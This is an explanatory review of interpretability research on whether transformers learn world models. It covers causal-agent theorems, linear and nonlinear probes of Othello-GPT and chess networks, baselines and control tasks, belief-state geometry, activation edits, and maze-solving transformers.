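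The network learned a method for finding causes. Because the causal links changed in every episode, its weights could not have stored them all in advance. Any model of a particular set of links would have to form in the activations as the experimental results came in, so a researcher who probed the network before its experiments would not find one.

Written explanations can also resolve confounding in the recordings. In another task, the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture together, so agents couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Lampinen and colleagues trained some agents to predict explanations that mentioned shape and others to predict explanations about colour or texture. When different objects later stood out in different features, each agent mostly chose by the feature in its explanations. The researchers caution that their causal graphs were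 small and had no cycles, and they still expect active learning to produce more robust strategies.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind are about an agent's performance rather than its data. They show that if an agent does well enough across enough situations, someone could work out a model of its world from its choices alone.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes the world as a *causal Bayesian network*, a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, with a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision, which affects its reward but not the rest of the world. The paper assumes that no single decision is best in every version of the world. The demanding assumption is that the agent chooses well after any "local" change to any variable,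 such as fixing or shifting its value, and after any random mixture of such changes. The agent is allowed to know which change has occurred.

If the agent always chooses optimally, we can recover from its choices the arrows and probabilities for every variable that influences the reward, except in some finely balanced worlds. If its expected reward is within δ of the best possible, we may miss some weak arrows, and the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

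The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a hidden lamp is on, and we want to know p, the chance that pressing a switch lights it. We tell the agent that someone will press the switch with probability q and will otherwise force the lamp off. The lamp is then on with probability qp, so an optimal agent guesses "on" once qp exceeds 0.5. If its guess changes at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. If p is below 0.5, qp can never exceed 0.5, so the alternative must be to force the lamp on instead. Repeating the procedure with the switch left alone shows whether pressing it affects the lamp.

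The theorem also implies that if recordings fit several causal explanations, as the taxi log does, no training method can guarantee an agent this robust from them without further assumptions.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop the changes to the world and vary the agent's goals instead. Here the agent's actions do affect what happens next. The world has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and has a fixed response to each history and goal. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach A, then step right and land on B", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of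 every transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

On the slippery floor, stepping right from A leads to B with probability P = 0.9. If δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.045 of the true value when n = 101 and within 0.0045 when n = 10,001.

This proof also relies on a switch between options. Suppose the agent must step right from A a hundred times and can choose between two goals: at most r of the steps reach B, or more than r do. Each goal requires a different first action, so that action reveals the agent's choice. An optimal agent chooses "more than r" when r is low and switches when r reaches 90, the median number of steps that reach B. The switch therefore shows that a step right from A reaches B with a probability of about 0.9.

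The result requires an agent that plans ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain any information about the actual probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work. They also tested the method on a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed some goals completely, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agent became able to handle longer goals.

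*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extends the result to agents that choose at random and to worlds that agents see only in part. The guaranteed estimate is less accurate when an agent randomises. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is sufficient.

None of this settles whether a particular transformer has a world model. Someone must first show that the network meets the performance condition, and most networks in this debate don't accept suitable goals. Othello-GPT takes a list of moves, and a decision transformer takes a number. If a network did qualify, the theorems would show that the transition probabilities can be reconstructed from its behaviour. They wouldn't show where the network stores that information or whether it plans with it, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. A giant table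 listing the right action for every history and goal would also meet the 2025 theorem's condition.

The 2025 theorem also guarantees less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. Transition probabilities describe what an action leads to, but they don't generally show which of two features caused the other when both change together. An agent can pursue new goals without knowing which feature is the cause, but it may need that knowledge if someone interferes with one of them.

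The theorems are more useful for ruling out general competence. If the transition probabilities recovered by this method are far from the truth, the agent must perform badly on some long goals, however well it has done on tests so far. But poor performance doesn't show that an agent has learned the wrong rules, since it might know the rules and plan poorly.

### Reading a causal graph from attention

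In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) looked for causal structure inside an Othello transformer and a chess transformer, both trained on games between people who were trying to win. They adapted a technique from *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) that treats attention as an estimate of how the tokens in a sequence influence one another.

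The method starts from a linear causal model. If X holds the values of the moves, G the strengths of the direct influences among them and U independent noise, then

X = GX + U, so X = (I − G)⁻¹U

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix (I − G)⁻¹ gives the total influence of each move on each later one, including influence through moves in between. An attention layer also multiplies a set of vectors by a matrix of weights between tokens. Rohekar and colleagues rescale the last layer's attention matrix and treat it as (I − G)⁻¹. They compute correlations from it and start with a link between every pair of moves. They then remove a link whenever a statistical test finds that two moves are independent once certain other moves are taken into account.

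In one Othello game, Black's first move flips a disc that makes Black's second move possible, but White's reply in between doesn't depend on the first move. The recovered graph has an arrow from Black's first move to Black's second move, but not to White's reply.

Rohekar and colleagues tested whether such graphs matter by giving each one a confidence score, based on how clearly the tests separated dependent pairs of moves from independent ones. On random legal games, which differed from the training games, both networks produced legal moves more often when the score was high. The full set of tests was also more informative than the raw attention weights. In Othello, the tests showed a significant difference between legal and illegal predictions for sequences of 15 to 22 moves, while the raw weights showed one only at 20 moves. Removing low-scoring attention heads (the parallel units of an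 attention layer) did less harm than removing high-scoring ones.

The pruning result is the best evidence that these heads help produce legal moves. It doesn't show that they help because they encode causes, since a head with a clear attention pattern might be useful for some other reason. The link between confidence and legality has a similar weakness. An unfamiliar position could both blur the attention pattern and make an illegal move more likely. The position would then be a confounder, like the jam in the taxi log.

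The method also builds in some of the structure it reports. This kind of transformer can attend only to the current and earlier tokens, so time order largely fixes the direction of the arrows before any testing. The tests assume that influences are linear with Gaussian noise and that two influences never cancel out exactly. Rohekar and colleagues accept that attention alone captures only associations, and that causal conclusions depend on these assumptions.

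Even a correct graph would be a limited kind of world model. Each attention head gets its own graph for each game, so eight heads produce eight graphs for a single game. The graphs connect moves to other moves but don't represent which squares are black or white, or how a move flips discs. A network could attend to the right earlier moves and still compute the wrong board from them.

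## Whether the world state can be read from the activations

The first two premises are that a probe can read the world state from the activations, and that the model, rather than the probe, computes that state. The best-known tests of both premises use board games.

### How to fit a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a network trained on Othello moves represents what is on square C4. We run the network on a few thousand games without changing its weights, and save the vector x that one layer produces after each move. An ordinary Othello program then replays the games and labels each vector black, white or empty, according to what was on C4 at that point. We then fit a classifier that takes x and outputs a probability for each label.

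The simplest classifier is a linear probe,

p = softmax(Wx)

where W is a grid of weights and softmax turns three scores into three probabilities that add up to 1. If x has 512 numbers, W has 3 × 512 = 1,536 weights. A two-layer probe is a small neural network in its own right:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the probe can detect combinations of features that no weighted sum can. With 128 hidden units, this probe has 65,920 weights. Reading the whole board takes 64 such probes, one per square, and researchers usually repeat this at every layer.

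The probe must then predict the square in games it wasn't trained on, because it could have memorised its training examples.

If the target is a quantity, such as a planet's velocity, researchers use a regression instead of a classifier and report R², the share of the target's variation that the probe accounts for. An R² of 1 means the probe's predictions are perfect, and an R² of 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average.

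### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT has eight layers with eight attention heads each, a 512-dimensional residual stream, and about 25 million parameters. Nothing in its input indicates that C4 is next to B4. After training on random games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time in new games. The rate was 5.17% for a copy trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained copy.

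Li and colleagues first checked whether the network had memorised its games. Every game of Othello opens with C5, D6, E3 or F4, so they excluded a quarter of the possible games by training another copy on 20 million games that never opened with C5. Its error rate on unseen sequences was still only 0.02%. The network therefore wasn't repeating memorised games, but the test can't rule out that it learned smaller patterns. As Li and colleagues note, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network with many local rules about neighbouring squares could apply them after any opening.

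They then fitted linear and two-layer probes to each layer. These are the error rates at the best layer, averaged over squares:

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of 47%. The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The two-layer probes were much more accurate on the trained networks than on the untrained one, with about one wrong square per board for the network trained on random games. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

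The researchers divided individual positions at random between fitting and testing, so nearly identical boards from the same game could end up in both sets. This could have made the results look better than they should. But the untrained network had the same advantage and its error rate never fell below 25%, so the overlap can't account for the difference between the trained and untrained networks.

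Two-layer probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares whose contents had stayed the same for some time, but not too long. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the network is slow to register a change and later loses some of the information.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

The linear probes failed because they were trained to predict the colour of the piece on each square. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but labelled each square as *mine*, *yours* or *empty*, from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it was. On 1,000 held-out games, a linear probe trained with these labels got 99.6% of squares right at the best layer. With colour labels, a linear probe reached 75.0% and a two-layer probe 98.7%.

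To see why the labels make such a difference, consider how ownership relates to colour:

| Player to move | Disc on C4 | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
| Black | yours | white |
| White | mine | white |
| White | yours | black |

A disc that is "mine" is black when Black is to move and white when White is to move. A linear probe for colour can only add a weighted term for "mine" to one for "Black to move", and no choice of weights gives the right colour in all four combinations. So if a network represents ownership, a linear probe for colour can find the empty squares but will do little better than chance on the rest. With about 53% of squares empty, its accuracy would be 53 + 47/2 = 76.5%, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

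A two-layer probe can compute a disc's colour from its ownership and whose turn it is. So the probe in the original study probably did some of the computing, but only this last step, because the network had already determined which discs had flipped.

Ownership is also more natural for this network to represent, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated as "trap your opponent's discs between your own", while a rule stated in colours needs two versions. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a representation, since the network may encode the same facts in different terms from those the researcher chose. In a grid world, for example, a network could represent squares relative to the agent or the goal rather than by row and column.

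Nanda and colleagues also found that a linear probe could identify which discs had flipped on the latest move. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed flips and false alarms, reached 97 out of 100. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a 2023 follow-up that found a linear representation of the board even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and a clearer one in deeper networks.

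### Whether the probe does the computing

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the objection to the original Othello result as "perhaps the probe computed the board, rather than the model." It is hard to dismiss in Othello because the list of moves always determines the board.

A network can't add information about the board that its input lacked, which Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, cites as a general limit on probing. But it can put the information into a form that a simple probe can read. An accuracy of 99% is therefore hard to interpret until we know what an equally simple probe would achieve without the trained network.

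Researchers can compare the trained network with an untrained one, but the result depends on how well they fit the baseline. Li and colleagues got about 73% accuracy from linear probes on their untrained network. Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37% for theirs, although always answering "empty" would score over 50%. A baseline that low makes the trained network look better than it should. Nanda and colleagues' other baseline, which predicts the most common contents of each square at each point in the game, is more useful and scored 61.8%.

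A second comparison keeps the trained network but changes the labels. The researcher makes up an arbitrary rule for labelling the inputs and checks how well the probe can learn it. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed these *control tasks* in 2019 for probes that read grammar from language models. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Take a network trained on walks in the six-square world. The real task is to read the agent's current square. For the control task, list all 124 possible runs of four moves and roll a die for each one to assign it a square from A to F. Every activation gets the square assigned to the last four moves. These labels have nothing to do with where the agent is, but the same run always has the same label, so a probe can learn them from one set of walks and get them right on another. It can do this only by memorising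 the list. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Probe | Agent's true square | Random label | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 96% | 31% | 65 points |
| Two-layer, 1,000 units | 99% | 88% | 11 points |

The two-layer probe is more accurate, but the linear probe is better evidence. A probe that can learn 88% of an arbitrary list could also have learned to work out the square from recent moves. The linear probe mostly can't learn such lists, so its 96% must depend much more on how the network arranges its activations. If a probe has low selectivity, its accuracy can't show whether or not the network represents the square.

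### What the moves give away

Even if researchers use simple probes and test them on random labels, a probe may score well by reading only the facts about the board that are obvious from the moves. For example, if Black played on C4 and nobody has flipped the disc since, its colour can be read directly from the transcript.

Garg measured how far such facts go, by training classifiers on summaries of the moves that never simulate a flip. The scores below are the share of squares that each one got right, on new random games:

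| What the classifier or probe receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The square and the move number | 0.62 |
| Also whether the square was among the last four moves, who played there, and its distance from the last move | 0.66 |
| Also who placed a disc on the square, and how long ago | about 0.80 |
| Othello-GPT's activations: linear probe for colour | 0.74 |
| Othello-GPT's activations: two-layer probe for colour | 0.89 |
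| Othello-GPT's activations: linear probe for mine or yours | 0.99 |

The third row shows the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. This baseline predicts colour more accurately than the linear probe does. Even in the original study, the linear probe's best accuracy was 79.6%, almost exactly what you would get by recording who played where and ignoring flips.

Garg expresses each score as a share of the possible improvement over this baseline:

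(probe − baseline) / (best possible − baseline)

For the two-layer probe, the share is (0.89 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.45. For the linear probe with "mine" and "yours" labels, it is 0.92. Garg fitted the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than earlier studies used, so these shares are low estimates. With the original two-layer probe's accuracy of 98.3%, the formula gives about 0.9.

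The result for "mine" and "yours" is the best decoding evidence for Othello-GPT. The probe is linear, and it recovers facts that require the network to have accounted for flips and that are hard to read from the moves alone. The result doesn't show how the network accounted for the flips. As Garg points out, a baseline with some rules of thumb for flipping would score above 0.80, and the network itself could be using a very large collection of such rules.

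The same check casts more doubt on some well-known results about language models. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes could read the coordinates of places from the activations of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. For places in New York City, the probes had an R² of 0.22 on the smallest model and 0.36 on the largest. Garg got 0.33 from the spelling of the names alone, since many contain a borough or a street number. But for places around the world, the probes achieved 63% to 77% of the possible improvement over spelling.

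### Chess, and games between people

Random Othello games are unusual training data, and there was some reason to think that the board could be read clearly from the activations only when a network was trained on them. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried their methods on the Othello network trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that this network had seen too few games, and turned to chess, where records are plentiful.

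Karvonen trained two transformers on 16 million chess games from Lichess, about 120 times as many games as in the human Othello collection. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. Both read each game one character at a time, so they had to learn that "Nf3" is a single knight move. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games it played, each game differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

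Each square could now be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, giving 13 possible labels. Karvonen fitted linear probes on 10,000 games and tested them on 10,000 others, using separate probes for White's and Black's turns. When the player to move is known, a piece's colour determines whether it belongs to that player, so separate probes avoid the problem with the first Othello probes.

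| Network | Squares read correctly |
|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% |

An accuracy of 99.6% leaves about one wrong square for every four boards. The untrained networks score 75% partly because many squares are predictably empty or still hold their starting pieces. A useful comparison would be a classifier given only the last move onto or off each square. Because chess pieces don't change colour, that information would probably get much closer to the true board than it does in Othello, so the trained network's high accuracy would be weaker evidence that it tracks the board.

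The chess networks also represented the players' skill, which isn't part of the board state. A linear probe could tell players with Elo ratings (the standard measure of chess strength) below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for an untrained network. Information about a player's skill helps the network predict their next move.

Karvonen, like both Othello teams, went on to edit the board in the activations and found that the network's moves changed to suit.

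### Seven model families and mixed rules

Since 2025, researchers have asked whether the Othello result holds for other architectures and other rules. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the same game collections: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When trained on 20,000 random games, six of the seven did worse if they had first been trained on language.

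When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, even with all the random games. If each move had an independent error rate under 0.1%, the combined rate would be under 0.2%. The next-move score therefore overstates these models' reliability.

Yuan and Søgaard distrusted probes, so they compared models with each other. They ran two models on the same games and searched for a linear map from one model's last-layer vectors to the other's. They then measured how closely the mapped vectors matched the second model's vectors in direction. The similarity scores range from 69.2% to 97.2%, depending on the pair of models, the games and the method of finding the map. Yuan and Søgaard consider these scores stronger evidence than the earlier probe results that the models represent the board.

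The comparison between models looks like weaker evidence that the activations encode the board. A high score shows that two models have something in common, but not what. They could share a record of which squares are taken, or of which moves tend to follow which. The compared models were also trained on only 20,000 games. At that stage, those trained on random games still made illegal moves at least 23.7% of the time, so they can hardly have shared an accurate board and the rules for using it.

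*MetaOthello* (2026) returned to linear probes and trained single networks on a mixture of Othello variants with different rules. The probes could still read whether a square was mine, yours or empty in each variant, though less accurately than in networks that had learned only one game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) looked for the rules themselves in the original Othello-GPT. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves, as expected, since the network's output has to make that distinction. They could also distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing where no disc would flip, and playing where only the opponent could legally go. A network trained to predict legal moves can treat all three alike, so the difference between them more likely comes from a representation of the board.

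### When the moves don't settle the state

In Othello and chess, the moves determine the board exactly, but in many worlds the observations don't determine the state, and a network can at most track how probable each state is. *Computational mechanics*, a theory of optimal prediction, uses the term *belief state* for the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the possible states, given everything observed so far.

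In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in small transformers. Their data came from *hidden Markov models*, which move at random between hidden states, with no actions, and output a token at each step. Their simplest example repeats a cycle of three steps: output 0, output 1, then output 0 or 1 at random. The states before these steps are S₀, S₁ and S_R.

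An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 0. If the machine was in S₀, it was certain to output 0, and it is now in S₁. If it was in S_R, it had a probability of 1/2 of doing so, and it is now in S₀. It can't have been in S₁. The weights are 1/3 for S₁ and 1/6 for S₀, so the new belief is 2/3 for S₁ and 1/3 for S₀. In general, if η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after a token x is

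η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of outputting x and moving to a particular next state, given the current state. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Different beliefs can lead to the same forecast for the next token. After 0, 1 the machine must be in S_R, and after 1, 0 it is equally likely to be in S₀ or S₁. In both cases the next token is 0 with probability 1/2. But the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 1/4 chance of being 0 in the second. A network that kept only its next-token forecast would lose this difference.

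The main experiment used a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the points that an ideal observer can reach in Mess3 form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from a residual stream of 64 numbers to the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared in the regression's output. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs, so that each activation was paired with the wrong one, the output collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

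Shuffling the labels shows that the regression didn't create the fractal. This is a weaker test than a control task, because shuffled labels follow no rule and even a very powerful probe would fail to predict them on new data. But the probes here were linear, so they were less likely to have learned the structure themselves instead of reading it from the activations.

A more serious problem is that in Mess3 the beliefs and the next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). No linear probe can show which of them a network represents, so the fractal could come from a network that computes only next-token probabilities.

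The other experiment in the 2024 paper avoids this. Its process outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This gives 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. A linear regression could recover the belief states, but only from the activations of all layers together, because the last layer had dropped some of the distinctions between them. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true ones with an R² of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network had therefore kept information about the hidden state that wasn't needed to predict the next token.

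Later work moved from small transformers to ordinary language models. Balcells and colleagues gave six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these processes themselves, so those are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data, and the models had to infer each process from the sequence. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, while shuffled and random beliefs gave very low scores. For processes whose belief states contain more information than the next-token forecast, the probes also recovered information beyond that forecast. For Mess3 they found no additional information, as the theory requires.

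A probe can recover much of the state even from a model that has not learned the underlying process. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a hidden variable with eight states that influenced otherwise normal text. A control model had seen all eight states just as often as the main model, but had not learned how one state leads to the next. The probe's R² was only about 0.08 lower on the control model. When the variable stays in one state for a while, recent tokens are usually enough to identify it, and most of the probe's success required only those tokens.

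Ordinary text has no known true state to fit a probe to. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) instead searched the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, and found 13 candidates. In three, a position near a corner predicted significantly more than any single feature did. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

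## Whether the model uses the state it represents

A network can hold information that has no effect on its output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes in a number x, computes three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs

y = (0 × h₁) + (2 × h₂) + (1 × h₃) = x

A probe could read x perfectly from either h₁ or h₃, but changing h₁ would not affect the output. Intervening on both can therefore show what probing can't, that the network uses h₃ and not h₁.

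To test whether a network uses the state it represents, researchers edit that state, work out which outputs the new state requires, and compare them with the network's actual outputs. For example, if they change the represented square to F in the six-square world, the network should predict up or left, whatever moves are in its input. Researchers have made such edits to Othello boards, chess positions, mazes and, in Beckmann and colleagues' work, a taxi's position in Manhattan.

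### Changing a disc in Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues used their two-layer probes to edit Othello-GPT. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations until the probe read the board they wanted:

1. Choose a target board B′ that differs from the current board in one square.
2. Run the network on the moves so far, up to layer 4, and take the vector x at the latest move.
3. Compute the loss L between the probe's reading of x and B′. Move x a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, where α sets the size of the step. Do this several times.
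4. Run the next layer on the edited vector, then edit that layer's output in the same way. Continue to layer 8.
5. Let the network turn the final vector into probabilities for the next move.

One edit is not enough because each layer also uses the unedited vectors from earlier moves. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the edited disc back to its old colour. Later layers kept the new colour only after more edits.

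Nanda and colleagues needed no gradients, because a linear probe already supplies a direction for each possible content of each square:

1. Take the probe's direction p for the desired content of the square: mine, yours or empty.
2. At each layer, add a multiple of it to the residual stream: x ← x + αp.
3. Let the network predict the next move.

They too had to edit several layers to change the predictions. They suggest that later layers may still use information from before the edit, or the network may repair its computations after a disturbance.

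Both teams scored the edits the same way. If N moves were legal on the edited board, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Each illegal move therefore counts as two errors, because it displaces a legal one. The baseline is the same score for the network's predictions without any edit.

| Test | No edit | Gradient edit | Added direction |
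|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 | – |
| Li and colleagues: change a disc, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 | – |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues: positions after move 30 | 1.99 | – | 0.11 |

Errors come in pairs, so an average of 0.12 errors per board means that at most 6 boards in 100 had a mistake. The unedited network averages little more than one wrong move per board, because changing one disc affects only a few legal moves.

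The second row of the table covers 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, so they can't have appeared in the network's training data. The edits worked at least as well on these boards as on reachable ones, which suggests that the network works out legal moves from the contents of individual squares rather than from a stored list of legal moves for familiar positions.

This doesn't rule out local rules. A board can be unreachable as a whole even though each line of discs on it is common, so a rule such as "this square is legal if the next disc is yours and the one beyond it is mine" would work on both reachable and unreachable boards. The edits also test only the step from board to move, not whether the network would update an edited board correctly after another move.

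Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn and measured how far the probability of the predicted move fell, to find out which squares the prediction depended on. In the network trained on random games, the prediction depended almost entirely on the discs that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it was predicting good moves as well as legal ones.

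### When the network has another way to find the move

An edit shows that a representation can control the output, but the network may not rely on it in every normal run. Nanda and colleagues found a reason to doubt that it always does when they compared how early the right set of legal moves and the full board appeared in the network. They checked for the moves by applying the network's final conversion step to each layer's activations, and used probes to check whether all 64 squares were correct. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end.

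A network doesn't need the state of every square to find the legal moves, so a repeat of the comparison included only the squares that make each legal move possible. The network still sometimes computed the legal moves before the state of those squares. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simple rule about empty squares and their neighbours may be enough to predict them.

But the edits still worked in these positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the same job, or that it makes a rough prediction in early layers and later refines it using the board. Either way, the represented board can override the simpler rule when the two disagree. They rarely disagree in a normal game, so we can't tell from the edits how much each contributes.

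The network also uses its record of which discs have just flipped. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for one such disc, the error measured against the board without that flip fell from 1.69 to 0.49. Editing the disc's owner directly has a clearly stronger effect. Flips may be only one of the inputs the network uses to compute ownership.

### Deleting a chess piece

Karvonen tried a similar edit in chess. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on its square (for example, "my pawn on c2") from the residual stream. He then sampled five moves from the edited network and checked whether they were legal on a board without that piece.

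| Network | Legal without the piece, no edit | Legal without the piece, after the edit | Legal on the real board, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |

The large improvement in legal moves does not by itself show that the edited network treats the square as empty. Karvonen chose to remove the piece the network was about to move, so the unedited network mostly fails by moving the missing piece. An edit that only made the network less likely to move that piece would also raise the score a great deal.

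The last column of the table is better evidence. After the edit, 14.6% of the 16-layer network's moves were illegal on the real board, but only 8.0% were illegal on the board without the piece. So at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only because the piece was gone. For example, a queen on d3 might move to c2, where the real board still has a pawn. To make such a move, the network has to treat c2 as available.

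The edit had side effects. In one heat map, it removed the pawn on c2 but also made the other pawns less distinct. When Karvonen edited only one layer of the smaller network, the success rate ranged from 7.7% at the first layer to 85.5% at the best one. When he tried many edit sizes for each move and kept any that worked, about 98% of moves were legal. That figure is an upper limit, because he chose the sizes after seeing the results.

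Karvonen also edited the network's representation of the players' skill. He subtracted the network's average activations in 2,000 games between weak players from its average activations in 2,000 games between strong players, then added the difference to its activations during play. After 20 random opening moves, the larger network won 16.7% of games against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish without the edit and 43.2% with it. A probe had classified 99.4% of such random openings as low-skill games, so the network apparently played badly partly because it was predicting how weak players would continue. Poor play in unusual positions is therefore weak evidence that a network no longer represents the board correctly.

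### Mazes as lists of connections

In a maze, a network has to plan a route as well as follow the rules. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained transformers on mazes in this format, with special tokens between the parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Connections, in random order | (0,1) ↔ (1,1) ; (0,0) ↔ (0,1) ; … |
| Start | (0,0) |
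| Target | (1,1) |
| Shortest path | (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) |

Each square has its own token, and nothing in the tokens indicates that (0,0) is next to (0,1). After training, a user supplies everything up to the token that opens the path, and the network generates the path.

The largest network that Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied, with about 9.6 million parameters, wrote exactly the right path in 82.4% of new 6 × 6 mazes. They fitted linear probes to its activations at the token that opens the path, one for each wall around each square. The probes could reconstruct most of the maze from that one vector, most accurately at the second layer. During training, the maze became easier to decode from the activations at about the same times as the network's performance improved most sharply.

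The maze is in the input, unlike the Othello board, so reading it from the activations is less surprising. The network had collected connections scattered through the list into a single vector, but the probes can't show that it used that vector to choose a path. Reaching the target isn't good evidence either, because the networks' paths often crossed walls. The same network, trained on mazes that filled at most a 6 × 6 area, reached the target 98.4% of the time in 7 × 7 mazes, but only 29.7% of its paths there crossed no walls.

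A smaller network, trained only on mazes without forks, had no clear linear map of the maze, but it had an attention head that attended to squares one step away along an open passage and very little to nearby squares behind a wall. Such a head could help the network follow a corridor by looking up connections as needed, without storing a complete map. The evidence for this head was also only correlational, and the researchers left interventions to later work.

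### Finding and editing a single connection

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) made those interventions on two new networks, Stan and Terry. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters. Stan solves 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%. The networks differ mainly in how they encode token order. Stan learned a separate vector for each position in the sequence, while Terry uses rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are.

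In both networks, attention heads in the first layer gather the two squares of each connection at the semicolon that follows it. They do this by attending to the tokens one and three places before the semicolon. In Stan, three of the eight heads do this. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, one of these heads mostly attends to white squares and another to black ones. Neighbouring squares always have opposite colours, so these two heads can collect both ends of any connection.

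Spies and colleagues then looked for the connections in the activations at the semicolons. Networks often seem to store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. The features' directions then overlap, so it is hard to edit one without disturbing others. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is a small network that expands an activation vector x into a longer vector f, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from it:

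f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

E and D are grids of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second part penalises active features, which pushes the autoencoder to use few of them for each input, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. Here x had 512 entries and f had 2,048. On average, about 21 features were active in Terry and 28 in Stan. When the researchers replaced the real activations with the reconstructions, the networks behaved as before.

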